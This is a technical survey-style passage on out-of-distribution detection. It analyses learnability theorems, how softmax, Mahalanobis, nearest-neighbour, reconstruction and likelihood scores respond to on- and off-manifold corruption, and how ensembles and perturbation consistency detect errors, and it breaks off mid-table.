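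This result is weaker than the one for corruptions that map the data onto themselves, although both end in chance performance. A self-mapping corruption defeats every gate, whereas the corruption that Zhang and her co-authors construct defeats one score and may be easy for a different score to catch. The theorem shows that a claim that a score detects "out-of-distribution inputs" is incomplete unless it specifies which ones, because every score gives up the ability to catch some corruptions in order to catch others. It doesn't show that detection is hopeless against the corruptions that occur in practice.

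A better model of the clean data therefore doesn't always make a better gate. If a density model's errors happened to make its density proportional to p/q, rejecting low-density inputs would be the same as the likelihood-ratio test. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate a milder version of this. They used an image-generating network as the true source of clean data, so that they knew its density exactly, and trained a smaller network briefly on 40,000 of its images. With photographs of celebrities as the out-of-distribution inputs, the true density had an AUROC of 0.96 and the poorly trained network had 0.98. The difference is small and comes from one pair of datasets, but it shows that knowing P exactly doesn't guarantee the best gate.

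Knowledge of the out-of-distribution inputs can make a much larger difference. In another experiment, the researchers trained a density model on photographs of clothes and used it to detect handwritten digits. Its AUROC was 0.097, because it almost always gave the digits a higher density than the clothes. When they trained the same kind of model to give digits a low density as well, the AUROC rose to 1.000, and the model described new photographs of clothes almost as well as before. But this model had been trained on the kind of input it had to detect, so the result is little evidence that it would detect unfamiliar kinds. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, likewise treat the likelihood ratio as a principled method for detection rather than a patch for density models that fail.

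A density score avoids this problem if the two distributions have separate supports, meaning that no input could come from both. Every out-of-distribution input then has zero density under the clean distribution, so a perfect density model catches them all. Zhang and her co-authors think many standard pairs of datasets meet this condition, since nobody would expect to find a photograph of a house number in a collection of animals and vehicles, but they concede that the assumption can't be tested. They attribute the failures to errors in the density models, and even a small error can cause one. Suppose there are a million equally likely clean images and 10,000 others that never occur. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the total probability to the others, and spreads it evenly, gives each of them a slightly higher probability than any clean image, so its score ranks every pair of a clean image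 and an out-of-distribution image in the wrong order.

Their optimism about separate supports doesn't apply to corruptions that imitate clean data. If a corruption replaces a handwritten 5 with a genuine handwritten 6, the resulting input could also have come from clean data. The supports really do overlap in this case, and no improvement to the density model will change that.

### What an algorithm can learn from clean data

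These limits apply even to a designer who knows P exactly. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask what happens when an algorithm has only a sample of clean data and must choose a gate from some fixed set. They judge a gate by its risk. For a gate that only accepts or rejects, and counts every mistake equally, the risk is its share of wrong decisions when a fraction α of the inputs are out-of-distribution:

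$$\text{risk} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{false alarm rate} + \alpha\times(1-\text{catch rate})$$

The problem is learnable if one algorithm's expected risk approaches that of the best gate in the set as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of clean and out-of-distribution distributions that might occur. The theorems also cover systems that classify the inputs they accept, but the main difficulty already arises with a single class.

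The impossibility proof for overlapping distributions has three premises. First, α can be any value in [0, 1), and the algorithm doesn't know it. Second, at least one possible pair of distributions overlaps. Third, the set contains gates that make practically no mistakes on clean inputs and gates that make practically none on out-of-distribution inputs. These can be different gates, so a gate that accepts everything and one that rejects everything satisfy this premise.

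Under these premises, the best gate depends on α. For the shift along u, if half of the inputs are corrupted, the gate with the lowest risk rejects values of u above 0.25. If one in 100 is corrupted, it rejects only values above about 9.4, which are so rare that it accepts practically every input. No algorithm can choose correctly between these gates from clean data alone, because clean data contain no information about α. Fang and colleagues conclude that if every pair of distributions is possible, detection isn't learnable for any set of two or more different gates.

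The problem is still not learnable under the AUROC, even though the AUROC doesn't depend on α. The score must rise with u to detect a shift to the right and fall with u to detect a shift to the left, and an algorithm that has seen only clean points has no basis for choosing between the two. The corresponding theorem requires only that two of the available scores rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders.

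The first premise can be challenged, because an operator may have a fair idea of how common corruption is. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that if the algorithm knows α, detection can be learnable for some collections of overlapping distributions. But learnable means only that the algorithm gets close to the best gate, which may be poor. They give a lower bound on the best gate's risk that depends on the overlap. When half of the inputs are corrupted, this bound is (1 − TV)/2. For the shift along u, it is 0.40, so even the best gate gets at least 40% of its decisions wrong.

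### Separate distributions can still be unlearnable

Separate supports remove this floor, because some gate then makes no mistakes at all. Fang and his co-authors prove that an algorithm may still be unable to learn a good one. Their theorem again has three premises, apart from the separation itself:

- For every input, the set contains at least one gate that rejects it.
- The set has a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility. It is the size of the largest group of inputs that the gates can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.
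- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a gate in the set can accept.

Neural networks of a fixed design usually meet all three when the inputs are continuous. In ordinary supervised learning, where the algorithm sees examples of every class, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning succeeds. In out-of-distribution detection it is part of the problem, because the boundary between clean and out-of-distribution inputs could have any shape, and a set of limited flexibility can't match all of them.

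The third premise fails if the number of possible inputs is finite, as it strictly is for digital images of a fixed size. Detection with one class is then learnable, but only if the set includes almost every possible way of dividing the inputs. For images of any useful size, this guarantee holds only in principle.

Fang and his co-authors also consider the case of a finite number of clean distributions, such as a few standard datasets. If the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a demanding compatibility condition holds. For each clean distribution, a single gate must be nearly the best in the set both on clean inputs and on every out-of-distribution source that might accompany them.

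Garov and Chaudhuri wrote their paper partly because they found these results too pessimistic given how well detectors perform on benchmarks. They distinguish two kinds of learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size, fixed in advance, that is large enough for every pair of distributions. Non-uniform learnability lets the necessary sample size depend on the distributions, so the algorithm may keep drawing clean data until it has enough.

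Their first result is that separate supports alone aren't enough for even non-uniform learnability, however flexible the gates are. Suppose clean data either fill the interval from 0 to 1 or fill all of it except a tiny gap, with all the out-of-distribution inputs at one point inside the gap. If the gap is small enough, an algorithm can't distinguish the two cases from a finite sample. To be safe, it would have to reject that point, but the same reasoning applies to every other point in the interval, so it would reject all the clean data. They show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) for every separate pair. With one corrupted input in 100, this bound is 0.0099, barely below the 0.01 risk of a gate that accepts everything.

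The same example disproves a conjecture from an earlier version of Fang et al.'s paper. The conjecture was that detection is learnable if the gates are simple enough for supervised learning and, for each pair of distributions, some gate does nearly as well as possible on both. Each gate in the example accepts the whole interval except for one point. Together the gates have VC dimension 1, and for each pair of distributions in the example one gate is perfect, but an algorithm can't find out which.

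Further assumptions turn several of the negative results positive.

| Assumption, in addition to separate supports | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between the supports | Yes | If the clean data also fit within a known diameter |
| A known limit on how sharply the clean or the out-of-distribution density can change | Yes | If the clean data also fit within a known diameter |
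| A convex clean region, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| A convex clean region, with clean data that have a density | Yes | No |

With a gap, every out-of-distribution input is farther than a known distance τ from all clean ones, so the gate can accept whatever lies within τ of a training example. It will never accept an out-of-distribution input, and it rejects fewer clean ones as the sample grows. If the clean data also fit within a region of known diameter, a finite number of small cubes covers them, and the algorithm needs enough data to put a training example in every cube that holds a non-negligible share of the clean data. The number of cubes in the proof grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a learnable problem may still need more data than is practical to collect.

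A limit on how sharply a density changes has a similar effect, because the density must fall to zero before it reaches the other distribution's support, leaving little probability near the border. If the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, a detector might accept everything that lies between training examples. This fails if nearly all the clean data lie on the edge of a circle, because the shape formed by joining any finite number of points on the edge leaves out almost all of the edge. Requiring the data to have a density rules this case out, but the data can still be concentrated so close to the edge that no fixed sample size is enough.

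Garov and Chaudhuri think that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have good properties of this kind. This is plausible when a benchmark pairs two visibly different sets of pictures. But a corruption that swaps one genuine digit for another leaves no gap, so the positive results don't apply to it.

They also suggest that some overlap may be harmless. If an out-of-distribution input lies among plenty of clean data and far from any class boundary, the classifier may handle it well, in which case rejecting it would gain nothing. This is a fair objection to judging gates by where inputs come from, but it doesn't help with the swapped digit.

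## What out-of-distribution scores measure

A designer who has only clean data must still choose a score, and the common scores rank inputs by different properties. Some respond to moves along the data manifold, some to moves across it, and some to both. These differences are easy to calculate in the two-direction example, where u runs along the manifold and v runs across it.

### Confidence in the answer

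The simplest scores use the classifier's own output. A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits ℓ_1 to ℓ_K into probabilities that add up to 1. The softmax score is one minus the largest probability. The energy score is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials:

$$s_{\text{softmax}} = 1 - \max_j \frac{e^{\ell_j}}{\sum_i e^{\ell_i}}, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = -\ln \sum_i e^{\ell_i}$$

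Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy score but not the softmax score, so the energy score also depends on the overall size of the logits.

Suppose a classifier decides whether u is positive, with logits 2u and −2u. Moving the point (0.3, 0.05) along u to (0.8, 0.05) raises its confidence from 77% to 96%. Both scores fall, so the corrupted point looks safer than the clean one. Moving the point along v changes neither score, because the classifier does not use v. Reversing the sign of u makes a correct answer wrong but leaves both scores unchanged.

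Real networks don't fully ignore off-manifold directions. Ordinary adversarial attacks move inputs off the manifold, and they succeed because the network's outputs depend on those directions. These moves can raise the network's confidence as easily as lower it, and an attacker can choose a perturbation that makes the network confident in the wrong class.

### Distance from the clean data

Other scores measure how far an input is from the training data. They usually do this in the network's feature space, whose coordinates are the activations in the last layer before the logits. The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a normal cloud of features with its own mean μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. It is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for the spread of the cloud:

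$$s(z) = \min_k \,(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

The formula divides the squared displacement along each principal direction of the cloud by the variance in that direction. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) point out in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* that this gives the most weight to the directions in which clean data vary least.

In the two-direction example with a single cloud, the score is u² + v²/0.01. Clean points average 2, and only 5% exceed 6. A point 0.5 from the centre along u scores 0.25, which is lower than 88% of clean points. A point 0.5 from the centre along v scores 25, which only about four clean points in a million exceed. The score does respond to long moves along the manifold, and (8, 0) scores 64. For a single normal cloud, it ranks points exactly as density does, so it gives the same gate as the low-density rule and catches just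 as few of the points shifted by 0.5 along u.

A popular variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the overall mean, measured with the overall covariance. Janiak and his co-authors found that it separated ImageNet photographs from other photographs better than the standard score did in most settings. But if the classes differ only in u, then v has the same mean and variance within each class as it has overall, so its contributions to the two distances cancel and a step along v leaves the relative score unchanged. A change that improves detection of unfamiliar objects can therefore remove the ability to detect off-manifold corruption.

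Nearest-neighbour scores don't assume that the clouds are normal. They use the distance from z to its k-th nearest training example, n_k:

$$s(z) = \lVert z - n_k \rVert$$

In the two-direction example with 10,000 training points, the nearest training point is typically about 0.005 away from (0.8, 0.05) and 0.25 away from (0.3, 0.55). A move in any direction changes the score if it ends where training examples are scarce.

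A score based on distance to the nearest training example can still miss a small step off the manifold when the examples are far apart along it. If the nearest example is 10 units away along the manifold, a step of 1 unit at right angles increases the distance to √101, or about 10.05, an increase of about 0.5%. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a geometric blind spot. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the paper reports 490 times as much variance in the main directions of feature space as in all the others combined.

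Their remedy splits the feature space into those main directions and the remaining ones, called the residual subspace. It computes a nearest-neighbour distance in each part, standardises each distance using the mean and standard deviation for clean data, and averages the two results. A displacement that is tiny overall can then affect the score substantially if it is large relative to typical distances in the residual subspace.

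### Distance from the manifold

Reconstruction scores are designed to measure only displacement from the manifold. A network f receives an image x and returns a version that should lie on the manifold, and the score is the size of the correction, ‖x − f(x)‖. In the two-direction example, a perfect projection gives f(u, v) = (u, 0), so the score is |v|. Moving a point along u doesn't change its score, and the point (8, 0) scores zero.

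Bauer (2026), in *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection*, counts this as an advantage because the gate won't reject an input merely for being rare. Bauer trains a network on photographs of flawless manufactured goods by pasting pieces of unrelated texture onto them at varying opacity and teaching the network to restore the originals. An ordinary autoencoder learns only to reproduce normal images and may reproduce a defect just as well. On two collections of industrial photographs, ordinary autoencoders had AUROCs of 0.630 and 0.549, while Bauer's network had 0.999 and 0.985, about level with the best existing methods.

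Bauer states the geometric assumption outright. A training corruption δ must point mainly across the manifold, so its component along the manifold is smaller than its component at right angles:

$$\lVert \delta_{\text{along}} \rVert \le \eta \,\lVert \delta_{\text{across}} \rVert, \qquad 0 \le \eta < 1$$

A step along v satisfies this condition, and a step along u violates it for every permitted η. Bauer uses the condition to argue that repeated corrections move an image towards the manifold, though the proof is preliminary. Small changes along the manifold count as valid variation, which the network should not correct. Bauer also concedes that "logical anomalies", which can look normal, may leave no residual. The Kerikeri sign fits that description, since a well-made 80 needs no correction to look like a speed sign.

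### Why likelihood misleads

A generative model can supply an estimate p_θ(x) of the density of clean data, and −ln p_θ(x) then serves as the score. One kind of model, a normalizing flow, turns random noise z into an image x through a reversible network. Its density follows from the density of the noise, p_Z, and from the amount by which the network stretches space around z:

$$\ln p_\theta(x) = \ln p_Z(z) - \ln \lvert \det J(z) \rvert$$

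J is the matrix of the network's derivatives, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the network scales a small volume. The density is high where the network squeezes a lot of noise into a small volume of image space.

The table lists all these scores for the same points, computed using the exact density and the classifier with logits 2u and −2u. Higher scores mark more suspicious points.

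| Score | Clean point (0.3, 0.05) | After a step along u (0.8, 0.05) | After a step along v (0.3, 0.55) | Far along the manifold (8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Energy | −0.86 | −1.64 | −0.86 | −16 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0.34 | 0.89 | 30.3 | 64 |
| Nearest of 10,000 training points | 0.004 | 0.005 | about 0.25 | about 4 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0 |
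| Minus log density | −0.30 | −0.02 | 14.7 | 31.5 |

Density seems to do everything a designer could want here except catch the short step along u, which no score in the table would reject. On images, it can fail badly. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) credits Choi and colleagues (2018) and Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) with discovering this failure. Models trained on CIFAR-10 often give higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and models trained on pictures of clothes give higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothes. The clothes-and-digits failure accounts for the AUROC of 0.097 that Zhang and colleagues measured.

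Kamkari and colleagues trained a flow on images of clothes and found that it gave images of digits higher likelihoods than its own samples. This is paradoxical because such models never generate the foreign images. Their explanation starts from the fact that probability is density times volume. A model can therefore assign an enormous density to a region and still almost never draw a sample from it, if the region is thin enough.

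They illustrate this with a mixture of two normal clouds in three dimensions, far apart from each other. The main cloud is wide in two directions, with standard deviation σ, and thin in the third, with standard deviation ε. The other cloud contains a small share δ of the probability and is wide in only one direction. The ratio of the densities at their centres is

$$\frac{p(\text{centre of the small cloud})}{p(\text{centre of the main cloud})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

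If σ is 1, ε is 0.0001 and δ is 0.001, the small cloud is about ten times denser at its centre, although only one sample in a thousand comes from it. Its intrinsic dimension is 1 instead of 2, which multiplies its volume by ε/σ. This explains why the paradox occurs when the foreign data are simpler than the training data. If the foreign data had more dimensions, high density over them would also mean high probability, and the model would generate such images.

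The researchers therefore accept an input only when both its likelihood and the model's local intrinsic dimension around it are high. With this rule they matched or beat the best results from other methods that use the same generative models. They explain how a region can have high density but yield no samples, but not why the model assigns high density to digits. For that, they draw on earlier work showing that flows mainly capture correlations between neighbouring pixels, which many kinds of image share. They also assume that the clean and foreign manifolds don't overlap, so the method doesn't help with a corruption that replaces one genuine digit with another.

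An exact density would remove the model's errors, but it wouldn't settle how to rank inputs. In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2021), Le Lan and Dinh prove that even a perfect density needn't rank anomalies below normal data. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates that measure the volume. If a smooth, reversible function g replaces u with a new coordinate y = g(u), the density at each point becomes

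$$p_y(g(u)) = \frac{p_u(u)}{\lvert g'(u) \rvert}$$

For example, g(u) = u/(1 + |u|) compresses the whole line into the interval from −1 to 1. The new density is the old one multiplied by (1 + |u|)². At the centre it is still 0.40, but at u = 2 it rises from 0.05 to 0.49, so a point two standard deviations out is now denser than the centre. If the new coordinate is the percentile of u, the density is the same all along the manifold, so (8, 0) is as dense as the centre. Both changes of coordinate are reversible and leave the data unchanged.

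Images involve the same choice. Image files usually store brightness on a curved scale rather than in proportion to the amount of light. The same photographs have different densities on the two scales, and probability theory doesn't determine which scale is correct.

The likelihood ratio q/p avoids the problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. Rejecting low-density inputs is the likelihood-ratio test for corruptions spread evenly over the chosen coordinates. Ranking images by their density in pixel space therefore implicitly assumes that corruptions are spread evenly over pixel space. The theorem implies that a better density model can't correct this assumption, but not that the assumption is always bad.

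### How much depends on the representation

The Mahalanobis distance depends less on the choice of coordinates than density does. Stretching or rotating the axes doesn't affect it, because the covariance changes to match, but replacing one neural network with another does, because that changes the feature space nonlinearly.

Peng and colleagues found that the same score can perform very differently depending on the network's training data. They used the Mahalanobis score to detect handwritten digits with two networks of the same design. The AUROC was 0.961 for the network trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.434, worse than chance, for the one trained on CIFAR-100. The digits were the same in both tests, but the clean pictures differed as well as the features, so the features may not explain the whole difference.

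Janiak and colleagues made a broader comparison, with ImageNet as the clean data and five other image collections as the foreign data. They set the threshold so that 95% of one group, clean or foreign, fell on the correct side, and measured error as the share of the other group that fell on the wrong side. With a tuned Mahalanobis score, the average error was 25.3% for a large vision transformer pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet and 45.5% for a transformer trained only on the standard version. More accurate classifiers weren't reliably better for detection, even when their accuracy was more than ten percentage points higher.

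Recomputing the score with only some of the principal directions of feature space showed which directions mattered for detection. For one transformer, the low-variance directions alone gave most of the detection performance, while a few high-variance directions were enough for others. A large average difference between clean and out-of-distribution images in a given direction didn't guarantee good detection, because the two groups can still overlap if both vary widely.

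Two properties of the clean features predicted performance across networks. One is the local intrinsic dimension m, and the other is the slope s of the within-class variance, which describes how quickly the variance falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. The lower the product m|s|, the better the detection tended to be. This is a correlation between networks, but the researchers also tested it by changing the geometry. They divided each feature vector z by a power of its length:

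$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert^{\beta}}$$

Setting β to 0 leaves the features unchanged, and setting it to 1 places them all on a sphere. This transformation controls the variation in feature length between images, which can be large enough to dominate the estimated covariance. Using m|s| to choose β from clean data alone usually gave better detection than fixing it at 0 or 1.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, reach a similar conclusion about a wider range of scores. They note that the Mahalanobis score worked well on small images but proved unstable on ImageNet, and that normalizing the features later solved much of the problem. They also trained a simple model on one network design to predict, from the feature geometry of another, which scores would do well. Compared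 with using any single score throughout, using the best score on the model's shortlist cut the average gap to the best available score by 55% to 80%.

The dependence is regular enough to exploit, but it means that a published AUROC applies only to a specific combination of score, network and data. An operator who fine-tunes the network has to measure the AUROC again.

### Noise, blur and fog

Natural corruptions are a fairer test for these scores than deliberate attacks, because nobody designed them to evade a detector. Peng and colleagues tried to distinguish clean CIFAR-100 images from copies with artificial noise, blur, frost or reduced contrast. These are the AUROCs for two of the seven corruptions and the average for all seven.

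| Score | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.797 | 0.687 | 0.740 |
| Energy | 0.779 | 0.710 | 0.745 |
| ViM | 0.842 | 0.592 | 0.717 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.911 | 0.761 | 0.841 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.934 | 0.766 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbour with a separate residual subspace | 0.949 | 0.776 | 0.877 |

Distances in feature space clearly beat the classifier's confidence. The separate residual subspace adds much less, about 0.013 on average. The paper's abstract reports an increase from 0.797 to 0.949 on Gaussian noise, but that is over the softmax score, and an ordinary nearest-neighbour score already reaches 0.934. Using the residual does not always help. ViM, an older method that combines the size of the residual with the logits, has a lower average than softmax.

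Every score in the table does worse on zoom blur than on noise. A plausible reason is that blurred pictures stay closer to the manifold. Adding independent noise to each pixel moves a picture almost directly away from it, whereas a blurred picture still has smooth regions and connected edges, as some real photographs do. The experiment doesn't measure distance from the manifold, so this explanation is a guess.

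Fog is a more realistic case because it comes in degrees. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) trained two networks to label every pixel of street scenes as road, car, pedestrian and so on, using photographs without bad weather. They then added artificial fog at three levels. Their detector fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the average features of each image. The accuracy figures below measure the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

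| Fog level | Detector's AUROC | First network's accuracy | Second network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.678 | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.872 | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| 0.02 | 0.985 | 68.5% | 51.9% |

The detector had trouble with light fog but almost always recognized thick fog, which harmed the networks' performance most. Schmidt and his co-authors argue that this makes the low AUROC for light fog less worrying than it looks. They say a faintly foggy street is so close to the clear streets in the training data that it hardly counts as out-of-distribution and has only a minor effect on the networks. They give no accuracy for fog-free images in this comparison, so we don't know how much the lightest fog reduces accuracy.

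Another of their experiments suggests that light fog can sometimes be harmful. The task was to find unexpected obstacles on the road, such as lost cargo. The researchers set each network's threshold so that it flagged 95% of obstacle pixels, then measured the share of ordinary pixels it flagged by mistake. At the lightest fog level, this share rose from 26.1% to 45.4% for one network and barely changed for the other. The fog detector's AUROC was only 0.605. We can't tell from a score that depends on the image's features which networks such a faint change will seriously affect.

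The networks' own uncertainty was worse than the feature-based detector at identifying unfamiliar scenes. On photographs of Indian roads, which look quite different from the European training scenes, the detector had an AUROC of 0.998. The uncertainty averaged over all pixels had an AUROC of 0.702 for one network and 0.095 for the other, which was usually less uncertain about the Indian roads than about the familiar ones.

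### Whether the scores answer the wrong question

Guérin and colleagues argue that detectors should be judged by how well they catch a model's errors, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection, rather than by how well they detect novelty. Their simulated perfect novelty detector missed some errors and rejected many correct outputs on altered images.

They then asked whether novelty tests at least identify the best gate. They ranked six detectors on 54 combinations of network and test set, once by how well each found out-of-distribution images and once by how well each found errors, and the rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which rejects any image whose features fall outside the range seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out in the novelty test.

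The change of target also affects how to build a gate. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A novelty detector should treat these images as normal because they come from the training data, but an error detector shouldn't. Removing misclassified images before fitting Outside-the-Box raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with practically no loss of precision. The gain was small but consistent across the experiments.

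In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li and colleagues raise a second objection, that scores based on a classifier don't even measure novelty. A classifier that separates cats from dogs needs only the features that distinguish them, and an aeroplane may have features typical of a cat. Conversely, an ordinary photograph of an ambiguous animal can make the classifier uncertain. The two-direction example contains an extreme case. If a network's features keep u and discard v, no distance in that feature space can detect a step along v.

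Testing the same scores against errors would address the first objection. The second implies that some scores lack the information to detect novelty at all. If so, a new test would reveal the problem but not fix it.

Defenders of novelty detection can reply that errors vary from model to model. Schmidt and colleagues want to define difficult driving scenes by whether the training data cover them, and they criticize definitions that rely on the performance of particular models. Engineers can fix a gap in the data by collecting the missing scenes. Measuring errors also requires labelled examples of the relevant conditions, which nobody has for unforeseen ones. Guérin and his co-authors concede that the case for novelty detection is strongest for new kinds of object. A classifier trained to recognize only cats and dogs can't label a frog correctly, so rejecting the frog never discards a correct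 answer.

The objection hardly applies to factory inspection, where the purpose is to find the defective part and there may be no classifier whose errors matter. It is convincing when the detector screens inputs to a classifier. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores based on the output probabilities were best at detecting mistakes on ordinary data, while other families of scores often did better at detecting foreign images. An operator who cares about both has reason to use two scores and test each against its own target.

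Judging gates by the model's errors still wouldn't make the altered Kerikeri sign detectable. Guérin and colleagues define an error by comparing the model's output with a correct answer Ω(x), a function of the input x. If Ω(x) is the number on the sign, reading the altered sign as 80 is correct, and even a perfect error detector accepts it. If Ω(x) is the legal limit, the definition doesn't work, because identical photographs of a lawful 80 sign and an altered one would need different answers.

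## Ensembles and probes

The scores in the previous section use a single trained network and clean data. The methods in this section add more networks or examples of corruption. An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, and a gate can treat disagreement between them as a warning. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, here to tell clean inputs from corrupted ones.

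### What disagreement measures

Many different networks can fit the same training data about equally well. They agree on inputs where the data determine the answer. On other inputs, each network's answer depends on arbitrary details of its training, such as its random starting weights, so disagreement between networks measures how far the training data leave the answer undetermined.

For classifiers, the usual measure is mutual information. Suppose that M networks give the class probabilities p_1 to p_M for an input, with average p̄. The entropy H of a set of probabilities is 0 when one class has all the probability and is greatest when all classes are equally likely. The mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

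$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

If one of two networks assigns probability 1 to a sign showing 80 and the other assigns probability 1 to it showing 100, their average prediction is an even split. The average has an entropy of 1 bit and each network's prediction has an entropy of 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If both networks assign equal probability to 80 and 100, the average is the same even split, but the mutual information is 0 because their predictions are the same.

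*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) popularized ensembles of separately trained networks. When networks trained on handwritten digits received images from other classes, they disagreed strongly about those that looked unlike the digits. Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute. It runs one network several times with random parts switched off and treats each run as a member of the ensemble. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith (2018) discusses why mutual information seems to detect adversarial examples, describes cases where dropout fails, and proposes ensembles of probabilistic models to improve the uncertainty estimates.

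Mutual information is high only when ensemble members confidently disagree. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that it detected most out-of-distribution images poorly because each network was already unsure about them. The members' average entropy worked better on those images. Mutual information did best on ImageNet-O, a collection of unfamiliar objects selected because they fooled a classifier. The paper hypothesizes that these images make the members confident in different answers. Disagreement is most useful in such cases because confidence alone would be misleading.

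### A linear ensemble in the two-direction example

The link to the data manifold is easiest to see with linear regression. Suppose each member of an ensemble predicts a number as au + bv, and fits a and b by least squares to its own sample of N points from the two-direction example. The training targets contain random noise with variance σ². The members' values of a then have a variance of about σ²/N. For b it is 100 times larger, because v varies so little in the data that its effect is hard to estimate. The variance of the members' predictions at a point is

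$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(u^2 + \frac{v^2}{0.01}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the squared Mahalanobis distance. A step of 0.5 along u from the centre gives a variance of 0.25σ²/N, and an equal step along v gives 25σ²/N, 100 times as much. This ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis score does, so it also fails to detect short steps along the manifold.

Each member needs its own sample because least squares has only one solution for a given data set. Deep ensembles usually train every network on the same data and rely on random starting weights for variety. Linear models trained on the same data also differ if they start from random weights and minimize half the mean squared error by gradient descent, stopping before they reach the solution. With a step size of 0.1, two members keep 0.003% of their initial difference in a after 100 steps but 90% of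 their initial difference in b, so the remaining disagreement is again across the manifold.

Deep networks aren't linear, so this equivalence is only a guide to how they behave. For example, deep networks in an ensemble can disagree in a sparse region between two clusters, where a single Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean might be small. The members of the linear ensemble also disagree strongly at (8, 0), which lies on the manifold but far from the training data. Diversity can therefore help detect on-manifold inputs where the training data are sparse and the models generalize differently.

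### Why models can agree on a wrong answer

When the members predict a number, such as a speed limit, their average squared error splits into two parts. Write f_m for a member's prediction, f̄ for the average prediction and y for the true signal:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-y)^2 = (\bar f-y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-\bar f)^2$$

The last term is the disagreement, and the term before it is the members' shared error. If four networks read the altered Kerikeri sign as 80 when the limit is 100, the average squared error is 400 and the disagreement is zero. If two of them instead read 100, the shared error and the disagreement are both 100. A gate can compute only the disagreement, because it has no access to y.

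Designers also want ensemble members to agree on familiar inputs. Malinin and Gales describe the aim as an ensemble whose members agree on data like the training set and disagree more on data farther from it. An ensemble that achieves this gives no warning about an altered input in a well-populated part of the manifold. Malinin and Gales argue that on-manifold adversarial examples lie near class boundaries, where members could plausibly disagree about the boundary's exact position. Such disagreement may help detect an ambiguous digit, but a well-made 80 is far from any boundary.

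Members can also agree because training leads them to similar solutions, even if the data allow others. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) compared the features that ensemble members relied on, using networks trained on handwritten digits and 512 images from each of three sets of characters. Ordinary deep ensembles showed little diversity. The paper's alternative method searches, for each image, for models that fit the training data but give a different answer. These models relied on more dissimilar features, and the difference was especially large for ordinary digits. Searching can thus find disagreement that doesn't appear when members differ only in their random starting weights, but it can't help when every model that fits the data gives the same wrong answer.

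Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested small ensembles on natural errors, meaning mistakes on unaltered test images. They trained five final layers on top of one fixed network, using small photographs, scenes and retinal scans. The ensemble's averaged confidence separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.851 for a single final layer, so the extra members added almost nothing. Separately trained networks might do better, since the five members shared every layer but the last.

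### Agreement under small perturbations

Instead of asking several networks about one image, a gate can ask one network about several slightly different versions of the image. Kalita and Singh made six versions by rotating the image two degrees, brightening it, raising its contrast, adding faint noise, blurring it and compressing it. Their consistency score combines S, the share of versions that keep the original label, with D, the average change in the network's confidence:

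$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-D)$$

An image that keeps its label in five of six versions, with an average confidence change of 0.1, scores 0.87. A gate would reject images with low scores. Scoring an image takes seven runs of the network. In practice, it was about 8 to 15 times slower than one run, but it needs no additional training.

The researchers attacked 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at three strengths, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 2, 4 or 8 levels out of 255. They did not design the attacks to evade any detector. The table gives the AUROC for separating clean images from attacked ones.

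| Score | Up to 2 levels | Up to 4 levels | Up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
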